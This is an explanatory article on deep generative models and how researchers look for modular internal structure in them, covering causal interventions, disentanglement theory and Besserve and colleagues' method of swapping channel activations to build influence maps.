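# Modularity and the internal workings of deep generative models

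## What are deep generative models, and what would explaining their insides involve?

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new data resembling the data it learned from, such as photographs of people who do not exist, paragraphs nobody has written before, or rows of synthetic medical records. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. The training data come from an unknown probability distribution, for example over all possible face photographs, and the network defines another distribution with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts those parameters until the network's distribution is close to that of the data. To generate a face, the model draws a sample from the network's distribution. For many models, getting "close" means maximising the average log-probability that the model gives to real examples.

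That recipe does not specify how the network turns its input into a picture or a sentence. Developers design the training process, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms after training. Some of them study whether a generator consists of modules, which are roughly groups of internal quantities that one can change without disturbing what the other groups do.

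### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the activations of earlier layers. In many image networks the layers are convolutional, meaning a small set of weights slides across the image and produces a grid of activations, one per location. Each grid is called a channel, and a layer may have hundreds.

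A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with each input. Editing a weight therefore changes the model for every future input, but editing an activation affects only a single run.

### Four ways of producing an output

A colour photograph of a face at 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The image generators described below all output such a list.

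A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two halves. During training an encoder takes in a real face and outputs a mean and a spread for each of a modest number of latent variables, perhaps a hundred. The training program draws a random value for each one accordingly, and a decoder turns those values back into 196,608 numbers. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

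where $x$ is the photograph and $z$ the list of latent values. The left-hand term is high when the decoder rebuilds the photograph accurately. The subtracted term, a measure of mismatch called the KL divergence, grows as the encoder's distribution $q$ moves away from a standard bell curve $p(z)$. That penalty is what makes the model usable as a generator. To get a new face one sets the encoder aside, draws a hundred numbers from the bell curve and runs the decoder, whose early layers typically compute coarse grids of activations and whose later layers compute finer ones. VAE faces tend to be blurry, and Lai and colleagues explain why: if several training faces lead to overlapping latent values, the decoder that minimises squared error outputs their average.

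A generative adversarial network (GAN) also maps random numbers to an image in one pass, through a network called the generator, but the generator is not trained to rebuild particular photographs. A separate network, the discriminator, receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this estimate more accurate and the generator to make it less accurate. After training, only the generator is needed to make a face. GANs can produce high-quality images, but their training is notoriously unstable, and they are now mainly used as auxiliary components in other generators, especially diffusion models. They still matter here because much of the early work on generator internals used them. For example, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) ran their experiments on VAEs and GANs in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure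 of deep generative models*.

Diffusion models underlie today's leading generative systems, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). During training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real image of a face until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this. Generation starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network receives the current noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise in the image. The sampling program then subtracts part of the estimated noise and feeds the slightly cleaner image back to the network. Lai and colleagues describe the process as coarse-to-fine, so the position of a head would typically settle before the eyelashes do. The network uses the same weights at every step, so a given channel has a series of activations for one image.

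Systems that generate images from written prompts have additional components. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying these systems, lists text encoders, the repeated denoising module, decoders and guidance mechanisms, which push the image towards the prompt. Many of these systems denoise a compressed version of the image, then use a decoder to convert the result into pixels. Text and image information interact repeatedly during generation, as *FairFlow* (2026) notes, so a detail such as "red hair" may not enter the image at any single step.

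An autoregressive language model produces a sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It splits the probability of a text into a product, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where each factor is the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry leaves the harbour at". The model, nearly always a transformer, looks up a vector of numbers for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream: each token position has a running vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. With $r_\ell(t)$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the update schematically as

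$$r_{\ell+1}(t) = r_\ell(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_\ell)_t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r_\ell(t)).$$

"Attn" stands for attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors. One head might bring information about "ferry" and "leaves" to the position of "at". "MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "at" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program samples one token, perhaps "noon", appends it to the text and runs the network again.

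### What goes in and what the network computes on the way

Latent variables are the random inputs, such as the hundred numbers that go into a VAE decoder or a GAN generator, or the initial noise of a diffusion model. Internal variables are everything the network computes between input and output, such as the activations of one channel. Besserve and colleagues describe a generator as a chain from latent inputs to internal variables to output, and usually take the channels of one hidden layer as the internal variables. A language model does not fit this chain as neatly, because its input is the text so far and the randomness enters at the end, when the program draws a token.

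The latent inputs of a VAE or GAN are statistically independent because the sampling program draws them independently. Internal variables can be correlated because they all depend on the same latent inputs. For example, skin colour and hair colour are correlated in photographs of people, and a good face generator has to reproduce that correlation. It may still compute the two in different channels, in which case someone could change the hair colour without changing the skin colour. Someone who examined only the latent inputs could miss this separation.

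### Why a generator is harder to explain than a classifier

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, compares classifiers and generative models by how much information they output. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, so there is one decision to explain. A generated text or image contains thousands to millions of bits, and a user could ask about any aspect of it.

The same difference shows up in experiments. If switching off one neuron in a classifier that scores whether a face is smiling lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, that drop is the whole effect on the output. Switching off a neuron in a face generator can change up to 196,608 numbers. The mouth might close, the cheeks drop, the shadows under the eyes shift, and the background get lighter. Someone has to decide which of these changes is the neuron's effect and which are side effects. Averaging the change at each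 pixel shows where the image changed, but not what changed there. A labelling network can detect that the smile has gone, but it covers only the properties on its list, and it makes mistakes.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, identify randomness as another difficulty. A neuron that closes the mouth in one face may have little effect on the next, so experimenters must repeat the test over many latent inputs. In a diffusion model, a change at an early step also passes through the network again at every later step.

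Language models avoid part of this problem. A single run of the network produces scores over a fixed vocabulary, so it is a classifier with many classes, and researchers can pick prompts where only one token matters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, used multiple-choice questions and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Having such a simple output to measure is probably one reason the methods are further along for text. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) finds that techniques for asking open-ended questions about a model's internal states are still mostly limited to language models, and *DreamReader* describes the methods for diffusion systems as fragmented and tied to particular architectures. Explaining how a language model writes a whole essay, though,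 is as awkward as explaining how an image generator produces an image.

### Setting values by hand

The experiments above all treat the network as a causal graph. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the definition: a set of variables, the values each may take, and for each variable a mechanism that computes it. Input variables depend on nothing else in the graph, nothing depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. In medicine or economics researchers have to guess at such a graph. For a neural network the graph is simply the program, and anyone with the weights can stop it halfway, overwrite a number and let it continue. (Outsiders do not have the weights of most commercial models, which, as Schneider notes, rules out many methods for them.)

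A graph with three nodes can show the basic operations. The latent variable $Z$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 5, the internal variable is $V = 2Z$, and the output is $Y = V + Z$. If $Z = 3$, the ordinary run gives $V = 6$ and $Y = 9$.

An intervention sets $V$ to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A counterfactual is the output $Y$ that the model would have produced from the same latent input, such as $Z = 3$, had $V$ been different. An ablation is an intervention meant to remove $V$'s contribution, which can be done in more than one way.

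| What happens to V | V | Y when Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary run) | 6 | 9 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 3 |
| Mean ablation (V takes its average value) | 5 | 8 |
| V copied from a run with Z = 5 | 10 | 13 |
| V set to an arbitrary large value | 50 | 53 |

The measured effect of $V$ depends on what replaces its ordinary value. In the same model with the same input, zero ablation moves the output by 6 and mean ablation by 1. Both figures are correct, but they compare the ordinary run with different alternatives, so a reader of interpretability papers has to check which alternative the experimenters chose. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists zero, mean and resampled values (the copied run in the table), and values from a run on a deliberately perturbed input.

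The last row has a different fault. The unmodified model can only produce outputs between 0 and 15, so it could never produce 53. Besserve and colleagues call an output a faithful counterfactual only if the unmodified model could also have produced it. The 13 in the row above qualifies, since the unmodified model produces 13 when $Z = 13/3$. But $Z = 3$ and $V = 10$ never occur together in an ordinary run, and in a large network such unusual combinations can cause behaviour that has little to do with normal operation.

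The choice of values can badly distort measurements of a latent variable's influence. A common way to measure this influence in a VAE is to sweep the variable from −3 to 3 and record how much the output changes. Roy and colleagues show that if the variable has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the decoder is roughly linear nearby, the sweep overstates its influence tenfold. Their remedy is to sweep three of the variable's own standard deviations in each direction.

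In a real network the experimenter must also decide what counts as a node. The Chinchilla study used attention heads and MLP blocks, and Besserve and colleagues used channels. Single neurons are a difficult choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (recognisable properties of the data, such as a curve or a dog's snout) than it has neurons, so that features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small networks.

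Causal graphs can also define what an explanation is. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as a low-level causal model and the researcher's hypothesis as a smaller, high-level one. To compare them, the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the network into another, makes the matching change in the hypothesis, and checks whether the two still agree. The score is the proportion of these changes on which they agree. At 100 per cent, the hypothesis is an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the variables it covers.

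### Understanding, manipulating and assessing

People open up a generator for different purposes, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a model to mean knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it. Zhao asks that a mechanistic explanation identify particular components or features, fit them together into a circuit, predict new examples, and be testable by intervention. By this standard, a map of which channels affect the hair in a face generator is a start, and it becomes an explanation when someone can use it to predict the effect of an untried change.

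Manipulation has an easier test to pass than explanation: whether the output changes as the user wanted, for example to darker hair on the same face. An engineer can find a channel that darkens hair by trying every channel, without knowing how the network uses it. Conversely, a researcher may understand how a network computes hair colour but be unable to change it without also changing the lighting, because the same channels encode both.

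Assessing a model means determining whether it is fit for a particular use. A company might want to know whether its image generator falls back on stereotypes when a prompt names an occupation, the kind of bias that *FairFlow* investigates. Testing prompts one by one gives part of the answer. Looking inside the model could in principle also show what it would do with prompts nobody thought to test. An explanation that covers most of what the network does with hair may be enough for an editor, but an assessor needs to know how much it leaves out, because the failure may be in the part it doesn't cover.

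## Why would separable parts make a generative model easier to understand?

If a face generator computes hair in one group of channels and the rest of the face in another, someone can study the hair channels on their own, and can edit them without checking what happens to the nose. If every channel affects everything, the only way to find out what an edit does is to try it. This intuition lies behind a series of papers by Michel Besserve, Bernhard Schölkopf and others at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018), in *Intrinsic disentanglement*, started from the complaint that generators are hard to interpret and modify, and proposed to measure how modular they are. Put together, the papers argue as follows:

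1. Real data come from mechanisms that neither influence nor inform one another.
2. If the parts of a model mirror those mechanisms, someone can change the model one part at a time.
3. A good fit to the data does not guarantee that the parts mirror anything, so developers should measure modularity and, where it is missing, enforce it.

### Mechanisms that neither influence nor inform one another

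Premise 1 is the principle of independent mechanisms. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, explain it with weather stations. Altitude $A$ affects average temperature $T$, and one can write the joint distribution of the two as

$$P(A,T) = P(A)\,P(T\mid A).$$

$P(A)$ describes how high the stations are, and $P(T\mid A)$ describes the physics that makes high places cold. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so $P(A)$ differs between them, but the physics is almost the same. The alternative split $P(T)\,P(A\mid T)$ is just as correct mathematically, but both of its factors differ between the two countries.

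With more variables, the causal split becomes $\prod_i P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ and each factor is one mechanism. "Neither influence" means that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and "nor inform" means that knowing some of them gives no information about another. The variables themselves can still depend heavily on one another, as altitude and temperature do.

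*Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for whether a cause and a mechanism inform each other. The test applies random transformations between the two and checks whether some property of the result stays about the same on average. Suppose a picture shows a red triangle that seems to cover part of a yellow square. The edges lie on seven straight lines, four from the square and three from the triangle. Either the triangle is in front, or the yellow shape is in front and has a notch whose edges happen to line up with the triangle's. These two accounts can be compared by rotating the yellow shape. Nearly any rotation leaves seven lines if the triangle is in front, but gives at least nine if the yellow shape is in front, because the notch no longer lines up with the triangle. The second account works only if someone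 chose the position to suit the shape, which makes it less likely.

Premise 1 gives a reason to expect parts that one can study separately. Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis, which they call sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) points out that a model split along causal lines then needs only partial retraining after such a change, while a model split in some other way may need full retraining.

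### What a mirrored structure would allow

The promises about manipulation and new combinations depend on Premise 2. Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2020) give an example in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, using a VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, almost none of whom have fluorescent hair. Without any hair labels, they found the channels that control hair in the last hidden layer and altered the weights from those channels to the output. The model then drew faces with fluorescent hair in various colours, while the haircut, which earlier layers determine, stayed the same. Such pictures could help train a classifier that would otherwise fail on real people with green hair. Colour is an easy case, though, because the last layer feeds directly into the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the paper acknowledges that the example exploits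 this.

Premise 3 matters most for assessment. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a classifier relies on the background when it recognises an animal, and uses a generator to put the same animal in new surroundings. If the generator's background channels also alter the animal, the tester can't tell which change caused an error. By measuring modularity, the tester can judge how far to trust the edited pictures. The 2017 paper ended by suggesting that developers apply the random-transformation test to a generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. In their 2018 experiments on face VAEs, Besserve and colleagues found modularity "to some degree" between the weights of different layers, and reported that they could increase it during training.

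### Why independent latent variables are not enough

Earlier work looked for separable parts among the latent variables, the random inputs. The goal was a generator with one input for hair colour, another for the angle of the head, and so on. Let $g$ be the generator and $T$ some change to its outputs, such as darkening the hair. In the terms of Besserve and colleagues, $T$ shows extrinsic disentanglement if a change to a single latent variable has the same result:

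$$T(g(z)) = g(T'(z)), \qquad T'(z_1,\dots,z_K) = (z_1,\dots,f(z_k),\dots,z_K).$$

Generating a face and then darkening its hair gives the same image as applying $f$ to the $k$-th latent variable and then generating the face.

The best-known attempt to train such a model is the β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty in the VAE objective by a number β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

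With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. To see what a larger β does, average the penalty over the training images. It splits into two terms,

$$I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent values pooled over all images. The right-hand term shrinks as that pooled distribution approaches $p(z)$, in which the latent variables are independent. The left-hand term is the amount of information that the latent values carry about the image. A larger β pushes both down, so, as *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains, it improves disentanglement and worsens reconstruction.

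The method can work well on simple data. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) used images of a single blurry blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four latent variables, and in places a small step in one of them made the blob jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the model used two latent variables and the blob moved smoothly. They attribute this to some properties mattering more than others for reconstruction. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place increases reconstruction error more than drawing it at slightly the wrong size, so the model encodes position more precisely. It can set the precision of each property separately only if the properties occupy different latent variables.

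That explanation depends on the data. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that, under the usual Gaussian assumptions, β controls only how much the encodings of different images overlap. Controlling overlap does not favour a variable that encodes hair colour alone over one that mixes hair colour with head angle.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Without assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can learn disentangled latent variables from unlabelled examples alone. The proof constructs a rival generator. Take a generator in which $z_1$ controls hair colour and $z_2$ the angle of the head, both drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and define

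$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. For normal variables combined in this way, zero covariance implies independence, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old. A second generator could take $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, undo the mixing and run the original generator. Changing either of its inputs would change both the hair and the angle, but it would draw the same faces with the same probabilities, so someone who has only the faces could not tell which generator made them.

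The full theorem covers any number of independent latent variables $d > 1$ with a density, whatever its shape. Let $F$ apply to each variable its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The mixing is then

$$f(z) = F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big).$$

Working from the inside out, $f$ gives each variable a bell-curve distribution, mixes the variables with an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries, and restores their original distributions. Because $A$ has no zeros, every output of $f$ depends on every input. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many rival generators. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

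The theorem leaves open whether the methods can work in practice under suitable assumptions, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Even with labels, choosing a model is difficult because measures of disentanglement do not always agree, according to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

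A little extra information can be enough to get around the theorem. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) considers pairs of images that share at least one underlying property, and proves that knowing how many properties differ is enough, even without knowing which ones. Causal structure is another candidate, which *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes as a way to choose among representations that fit the observations equally well.

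### From the inputs to the internal variables

Even a perfect set of independent latent variables would be the wrong target for some properties. Besserve and colleagues give the example of a generator with one latent variable for skin colour alone and another for hair colour alone, which would lose the correlation between the two. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which a good representation should treat as separate.

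A toy generator shows how changing internal variables directly avoids the difficulty. It has two independent inputs, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each uniform between 0 and 1. Its internal variables are skin darkness, $S = Z_1$, and hair darkness, $H = Z_2^{1/(1+Z_1)}$. Average hair darkness rises from 1/2 for the lightest skin to 2/3 for the darkest, so the two are correlated. When $Z_1 = 0$ and $Z_2 = 0.25$, $S$ is 0 and $H$ is 0.25. Raising $Z_1$ to 1 darkens the skin to 1 but also darkens the hair to 0.5. Setting $S$ itself to 1 darkens the skin and leaves the hair at 0.25.

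Besserve and colleagues define intrinsic disentanglement to cover this kind of change. Let $v$ be the internal variables at some layer, $\tilde g$ the rest of the network from that layer to the output, and $\mathcal{E}$ a group of those variables. A change $T$ is intrinsically disentangled with respect to $\mathcal{E}$ if

$$T(\tilde g(v)) = \tilde g(T'(v)), \qquad \text{where } T' \text{ alters only the variables in } \mathcal{E}.$$

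$T$ must also turn every output of the model into another output of the model. It does in the toy case, where the unmodified generator can produce dark skin with hair at 0.25 when $Z_1 = 1$ and $Z_2 = 0.0625$. They proved that an intervention that sets a group of internal variables to chosen values satisfies this definition if and only if it always yields faithful counterfactuals. The group may contain many neurons, since neurons whose activities are closely tied may have no useful meaning individually.

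Under Besserve and colleagues' strict definition, a group of variables is a module if every setting of the group that the model can produce can occur with every setting of the other variables. $S$ and $H$ meet this definition because every hair value can occur with every skin value, although how often it does so depends on the skin value. In the published version of the paper, they write that the requirement of statistical independence "can be advantageously relaxed".

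This definition is hard to reconcile with the promise of new combinations, because under it, swapping parts always produces something the model could already have made. Fluorescent hair is outside that range, as is any pairing the trained model cannot produce. Besserve and colleagues recognise that an output outside this range may be either a useful extrapolation or an artefact. The definition provides no way to distinguish the two, so the case for new combinations depends on the parts matching mechanisms in the world.

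### Objections and replies

The world may not split cleanly into parts. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend that a model have modules corresponding to the world's if the world is modular. They concede that it is hard to say in general when high-level variables have well-defined interventions, and that one can treat an object as a single thing or as a set of parts. In a face, for example, the hairline belongs as much to the forehead as to the hair. They argue that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which changes one can observe. The 2017 paper likewise presents independence as an idealisation that holds only approximately.

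Much of the case holds without premise 1. Intrinsic disentanglement is a property of the network alone, so separable hair channels help someone editing an image whether or not nature has a separate mechanism for hair. But without premise 1, we lose the reason to expect sensible results outside the training data.

A more serious difficulty is that a network can fit the data perfectly without copying its causes. The 2020 paper makes this precise with a toy "eye generator". One step chooses two positions a fixed distance apart, and the next draws an eye at each. But for any invertible operation $\omega$ that the layers can absorb,

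$$f_2 \circ f_1 = (f_2 \circ \omega) \circ (\omega^{-1} \circ f_1),$$

so a network can distort the result of the first step and correct the distortion in the second. The pictures are identical. In the true version, stretching the first step horizontally moves the eyes apart, but in the distorted version the same stretch need not do so. This is the Locatello construction again, moved from the inputs to the space between two layers.

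*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One of them, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the same architecture random weights and trained it conventionally, by gradient descent, until it drew an effectively identical skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture meaninglessly. This disorder remained when the researchers looked at the activations along different axes.

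These networks are tiny, and neither is a generative model in the usual sense, because each produces only one image. The comparison proves that networks with identical outputs can have very different internals, but it does not show how common tangled internals are in large generators. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on the observed data but differ under intervention.

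This objection partly helps the argument, because it is the reason for premise 3. If a good fit guaranteed good internal structure, nobody would need to measure or enforce that structure. But the objection also means that anyone who wants a modular model must specify what counts as close enough to the true causes. In 2020 Besserve and colleagues proposed a weaker standard than an exact copy. The network need only give the same range of results as the true process under a chosen family of interventions, such as horizontal stretches. This standard is only slightly weaker. In a one-dimensional version of the eye model, they proved that a network meets it only if it matches the true one up to a multiplicative factor. Checking it also requires knowing the true process, so in practice they use a version of the random-transformation test instead. They also argue that ordinary training can itself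 reduce independence between layers.

Finally, a separable part may still be hard to interpret. Besserve and colleagues swapped activations between images to sort the channels of a face GAN into three groups. One group affected the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the picture. Exchanging a group between two faces still gave good-looking results, but these groups aren't concepts a person would have chosen. The groups in their VAE matched background, face and hair much better.

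They reply that the definition leaves meaning out on purpose. Which features of an image count as meaningful is partly subjective, and a definition that mentions only the network lets researchers test for separability before they argue about names. They can then define a feature such as hair colour as disentangled if all the changes that affect only hair colour act through the same group of internal variables. This is a fair answer for someone editing images, who can judge whether the result is useful. It is weaker for someone trying to understand the model, who may be able to exchange the group containing the eyes, the mouth and the top of the head safely and still not know how to describe it.

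## How does swapping internal activations reveal modules?

*Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve et al., ICLR 2020) describes a way to look for the channels in a trained face generator that draw a particular feature, such as the hair. The method is to generate two faces, copy the activations of some channels from the second run into the first, and run the rest of the network to produce a "hybrid" image. If the copied channels form a module, the hybrid is a face that the generator could have produced without the swap, with one aspect taken from the second face. Making a hybrid requires no labelled images or retraining.

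### When a swap stays within the model's range

Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all images that a generator $g$ can produce. Setting a group of internal variables to values $h$ turns $g$ into an altered generator $g_h$. To find the counterfactual for an image $y$, one works back to the latent input that produced it and runs the altered generator on that input:

$$y \mapsto g_h(g^{-1}(y)).$$

The intervention yields faithful counterfactuals if this operation turns every image in $\mathcal{Y}$ into an image in $\mathcal{Y}$. The definition assumes that no two latent inputs give the same image, which is necessary for working back from an image to its latent input.

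In symbols, the strict definition of a module is a condition on the states of a hidden layer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of all states that the layer takes in ordinary runs, $\mathcal{V}^{\mathcal{E}}$ the set of values that a group $\mathcal{E}$ takes, and $\mathcal{V}^{\overline{\mathcal{E}}}$ the set of values that the other variables take. The group is a module if

$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}^{\mathcal{E}} \times \mathcal{V}^{\overline{\mathcal{E}}}.$$

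The right-hand side is a Cartesian product, the set of all possible pairings. Suppose a layer has just two on-off variables, A for grey hair and B for wrinkles, and someone copies B from a run in state (1,1) into a run in state (0,0).

| States in ordinary runs | State after the swap | Does it occur in ordinary runs? | Is B a module? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,1) only | (0,1) | No | No |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) | (0,1) | Yes | Yes |

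If only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, the later layers were never trained on (0,1), so training did not determine their output for it. They might produce wrinkles with dark hair, or a smear. If all four states occur, the swap produces an image that the generator also produces without a swap.

The definition depends only on whether a pairing can occur, however rarely. If (0,1) occurred once in a billion faces, B would still be a module, although training would have had little effect on how the network responds to that state.

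Besserve and colleagues prove that a group is safe to swap if it shares no latent inputs with the rest of the layer. The sampling program draws latent inputs independently, so any values of the group can occur with any values of the rest of the layer. A group that does share latent inputs can still be a module, as the skin and hair variables of the earlier toy generator showed.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) reached the same condition by studying language models. They proved that swapping individual variables always produces ordinary states if and only if the set of ordinary states is a Cartesian product, which most shapes are not. For example, if the states of two variables fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, a swap between $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ can produce $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc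 because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin.

One of their examples shows how such a state can mislead an experimenter. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and the network's decision depends on the sign of $y$. In ordinary runs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. One run has the state (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives $y = 1$, and another has (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives $y = -1$. Copying $h_2$ from the second run into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$. The decision has flipped to match the second run, so $h_2$ looks like the variable that carries it, even though it has no effect on any ordinary run.

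Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. But they measured three common kinds of intervention on Llama language models, and all three moved the activations away from their usual distribution. They add that this shift alone does not invalidate the experiments, since it may not affect later layers.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying networks that score language models' answers, includes an automatic check for this problem. It stores the mean and covariance of each component's ordinary activations and flags any swapped activation more than two standard deviations from the mean. It classes a flagged activation as harmful if the swap changed the score substantially. A threshold of two makes sense for a single number, but a normally distributed vector of 100 numbers is typically about ten standard deviations from the mean by this measure,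 so the check would flag nearly every ordinary activation too.

### From hybrids to influence maps

It is hard to describe all the states that a layer with dozens or hundreds of channels can take, so Besserve and colleagues test the product condition indirectly. They copy the group's values from an actual run, which guarantees that the group can take them. They then judge from the resulting image whether those values also fit the other channels.

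To make a hybrid, they draw two latent inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ independently and run the generator on both. They record the group's activations $v(z_2)$ from the run on $z_2$. Then they run the generator on $z_1$, overwrite the group with the recorded values, and compute the remaining layers as usual. The influence map of the group is the average absolute change at each pixel over many such pairs:

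$$IM(\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_1}\left|\,Y^{\mathcal{E}}_{v(z_2)}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\right|.$$

Here $Y(z_1)$ is the original image and $Y^{\mathcal{E}}_{v(z_2)}(z_1)$ is the hybrid. The absolute value prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If the swap brightens a pixel from 0.2 to 0.7 in one pair and darkens it from 0.7 to 0.2 in another, the plain average is 0, but the average absolute change is 0.5. Averaging over red, green and blue gives a single greyscale map, which is brightest where the swap changes the image most.

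That measures a group of channels once someone has chosen it, but a layer with 64 channels has more than $10^{19}$ possible groups, too many to try. Besserve and colleagues instead compute a map for each channel and group the channels whose maps look alike. They smooth each map slightly, then set the brightest quarter of its pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. Each map becomes one row of a matrix $S$, with a column for every pixel.

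They then apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates $S$ by a product $WH$ of two smaller matrices without negative entries. The rows of $H$ are template maps, and each row of $W$ gives each template's weight in one channel's map. The experimenter chooses the number of templates, and each channel belongs to the cluster of its highest-weighted template.

Take four channels and three pixels: one in the corner of the picture, one at the edge of the head, and one on the nose. Two channels affect the corner and the edge, and the other two affect the edge and the nose. The factorisation is

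$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two templates are a background and a face, and both include the edge of the head. The method can handle this overlap because each template also has a pixel that the other doesn't.

### What the proof covers

Besserve and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right groups in a toy generator. It has $K$ independent latent variables, each uniformly distributed, and each one drives its own group of $n$ channels, with $n$ greater than 1:

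$$V_k = S(H_k Z_k), \qquad Y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W^k V_k.$$

Here $S$ (not the matrix above) is a strictly increasing function applied to each channel separately, and $H_k$ and $W^k$ are weights drawn at random from continuous distributions. There are more pixels than channels, and each group affects a fixed set of pixels, including at least one that no other group affects. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every group is a module, and factorising the table of which channel affects which pixel recovers the groups. The factorisation is unique apart from trivial changes, such as listing the templates in a different order.

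The assumption about pixels is essential. Suppose the background channels affect only the corner and the edge, (1,1,0), while the face channels affect all three pixels, (1,1,1). Those two patterns could serve as templates, but (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) would reproduce the table just as well. With the second pair, the face channels use both templates equally, so the procedure can't assign those channels to a cluster.

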